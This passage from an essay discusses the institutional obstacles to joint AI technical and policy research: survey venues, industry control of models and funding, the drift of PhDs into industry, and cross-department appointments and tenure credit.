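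*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) argues for fewer machine-written surveys, but it also says that authors turn to arXiv partly because few formal venues welcome surveys. It recommends creating a prestigious venue with strong review. That would also help address Bommasani's complaint that AI researchers value new findings above synthesis.

### Money, access and jobs

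Companies influence joint work even when they forbid nothing, because university groups need models to study and chips to run them on, and both mostly belong to the firms that the research may help to regulate. In Bucknall and Trager's interviews, academics said that projects often depended on whether they could get access. Conferences also need company money. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) describes the company as a Diamond Sponsor presenting more than 130 accepted papers, and separately mentions six position papers.

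None of this shows that Google influenced which papers ICML accepted, and the review process makes such influence difficult. Influence is more likely earlier, when doctoral students who hope for an internship choose topics that won't annoy anyone, and studies of published papers can't detect the projects those students never started.

Company researchers can reply that they do much of the useful work themselves. Most of the researchers who developed the four-level framework for measuring concepts such as stereotyping were at Microsoft Research, and nothing in it makes Microsoft look good. Contracts can also protect outside researchers. Anthropic, for example, agreed that its academic partners could publish findings it disliked. A university could refuse to sign any access agreement without such a clause, but a group with no other source of data would have little leverage.

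Industry jobs also draw researchers away. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2024* found that 70.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022 and 20% into academia, whereas the shares were about equal in 2011. Industry offers better pay and far more computing, so a policy center that wants a technical partner is often competing for someone who could earn several times as much elsewhere. Government can't match the pay either. It can offer researchers the chance to help write rules, which some will prefer to publishing papers. But two years of writing confidential memos leaves a gap in their publication list that a university may hold against them.

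A former engineer may do more good in a regulator's office than in a university department, and some who leave will return knowing what officials need. Universities could make returning easier by pausing the tenure clock during government service and by letting officials vouch for work that the tenure committee can't read.

### Appointments that cross departments

The most direct remedy is to hire people whose jobs cover both fields. Peter Henderson's appointments at Princeton span computer science and public affairs. This kind of position provides colleagues in both fields, but a junior professor with two departments may also have two sets of meetings and two groups of senior people to satisfy. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, works in Harvard's school of public policy. A single school can set one standard, and a policy school is used to giving credit for reports. But machine learning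 departments may gradually stop seeing such a person as one of their own, which would matter if the person wanted to move or to recruit technical students.

Labs can reduce the career risk of joint work for students. Oxford's governance students enter through technical departments and have a policy co-supervisor, so they should finish with a degree that both technical and policy employers recognize. A lab can also give a law student and an engineering student one paper each from the same project, though it can't promise either of them a permanent job.

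Nobody has shown that these arrangements improve careers or policy. The visible examples are people who succeeded, often with two advanced degrees, and they might have done well under any system. A fair test would follow everyone hired into joint posts, including those who left, and compare them with similar researchers in single departments on tenure, output and government use of their work. Such a test would take years because there are so few joint posts and most are recent.

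In the meantime, a department could state in its offer letters whether a law review article counts as a major publication, how much credit a co-lead author receives, and who will judge a policy report. An assistant professor would then know, before spending a year on a joint paper, whether it would count.
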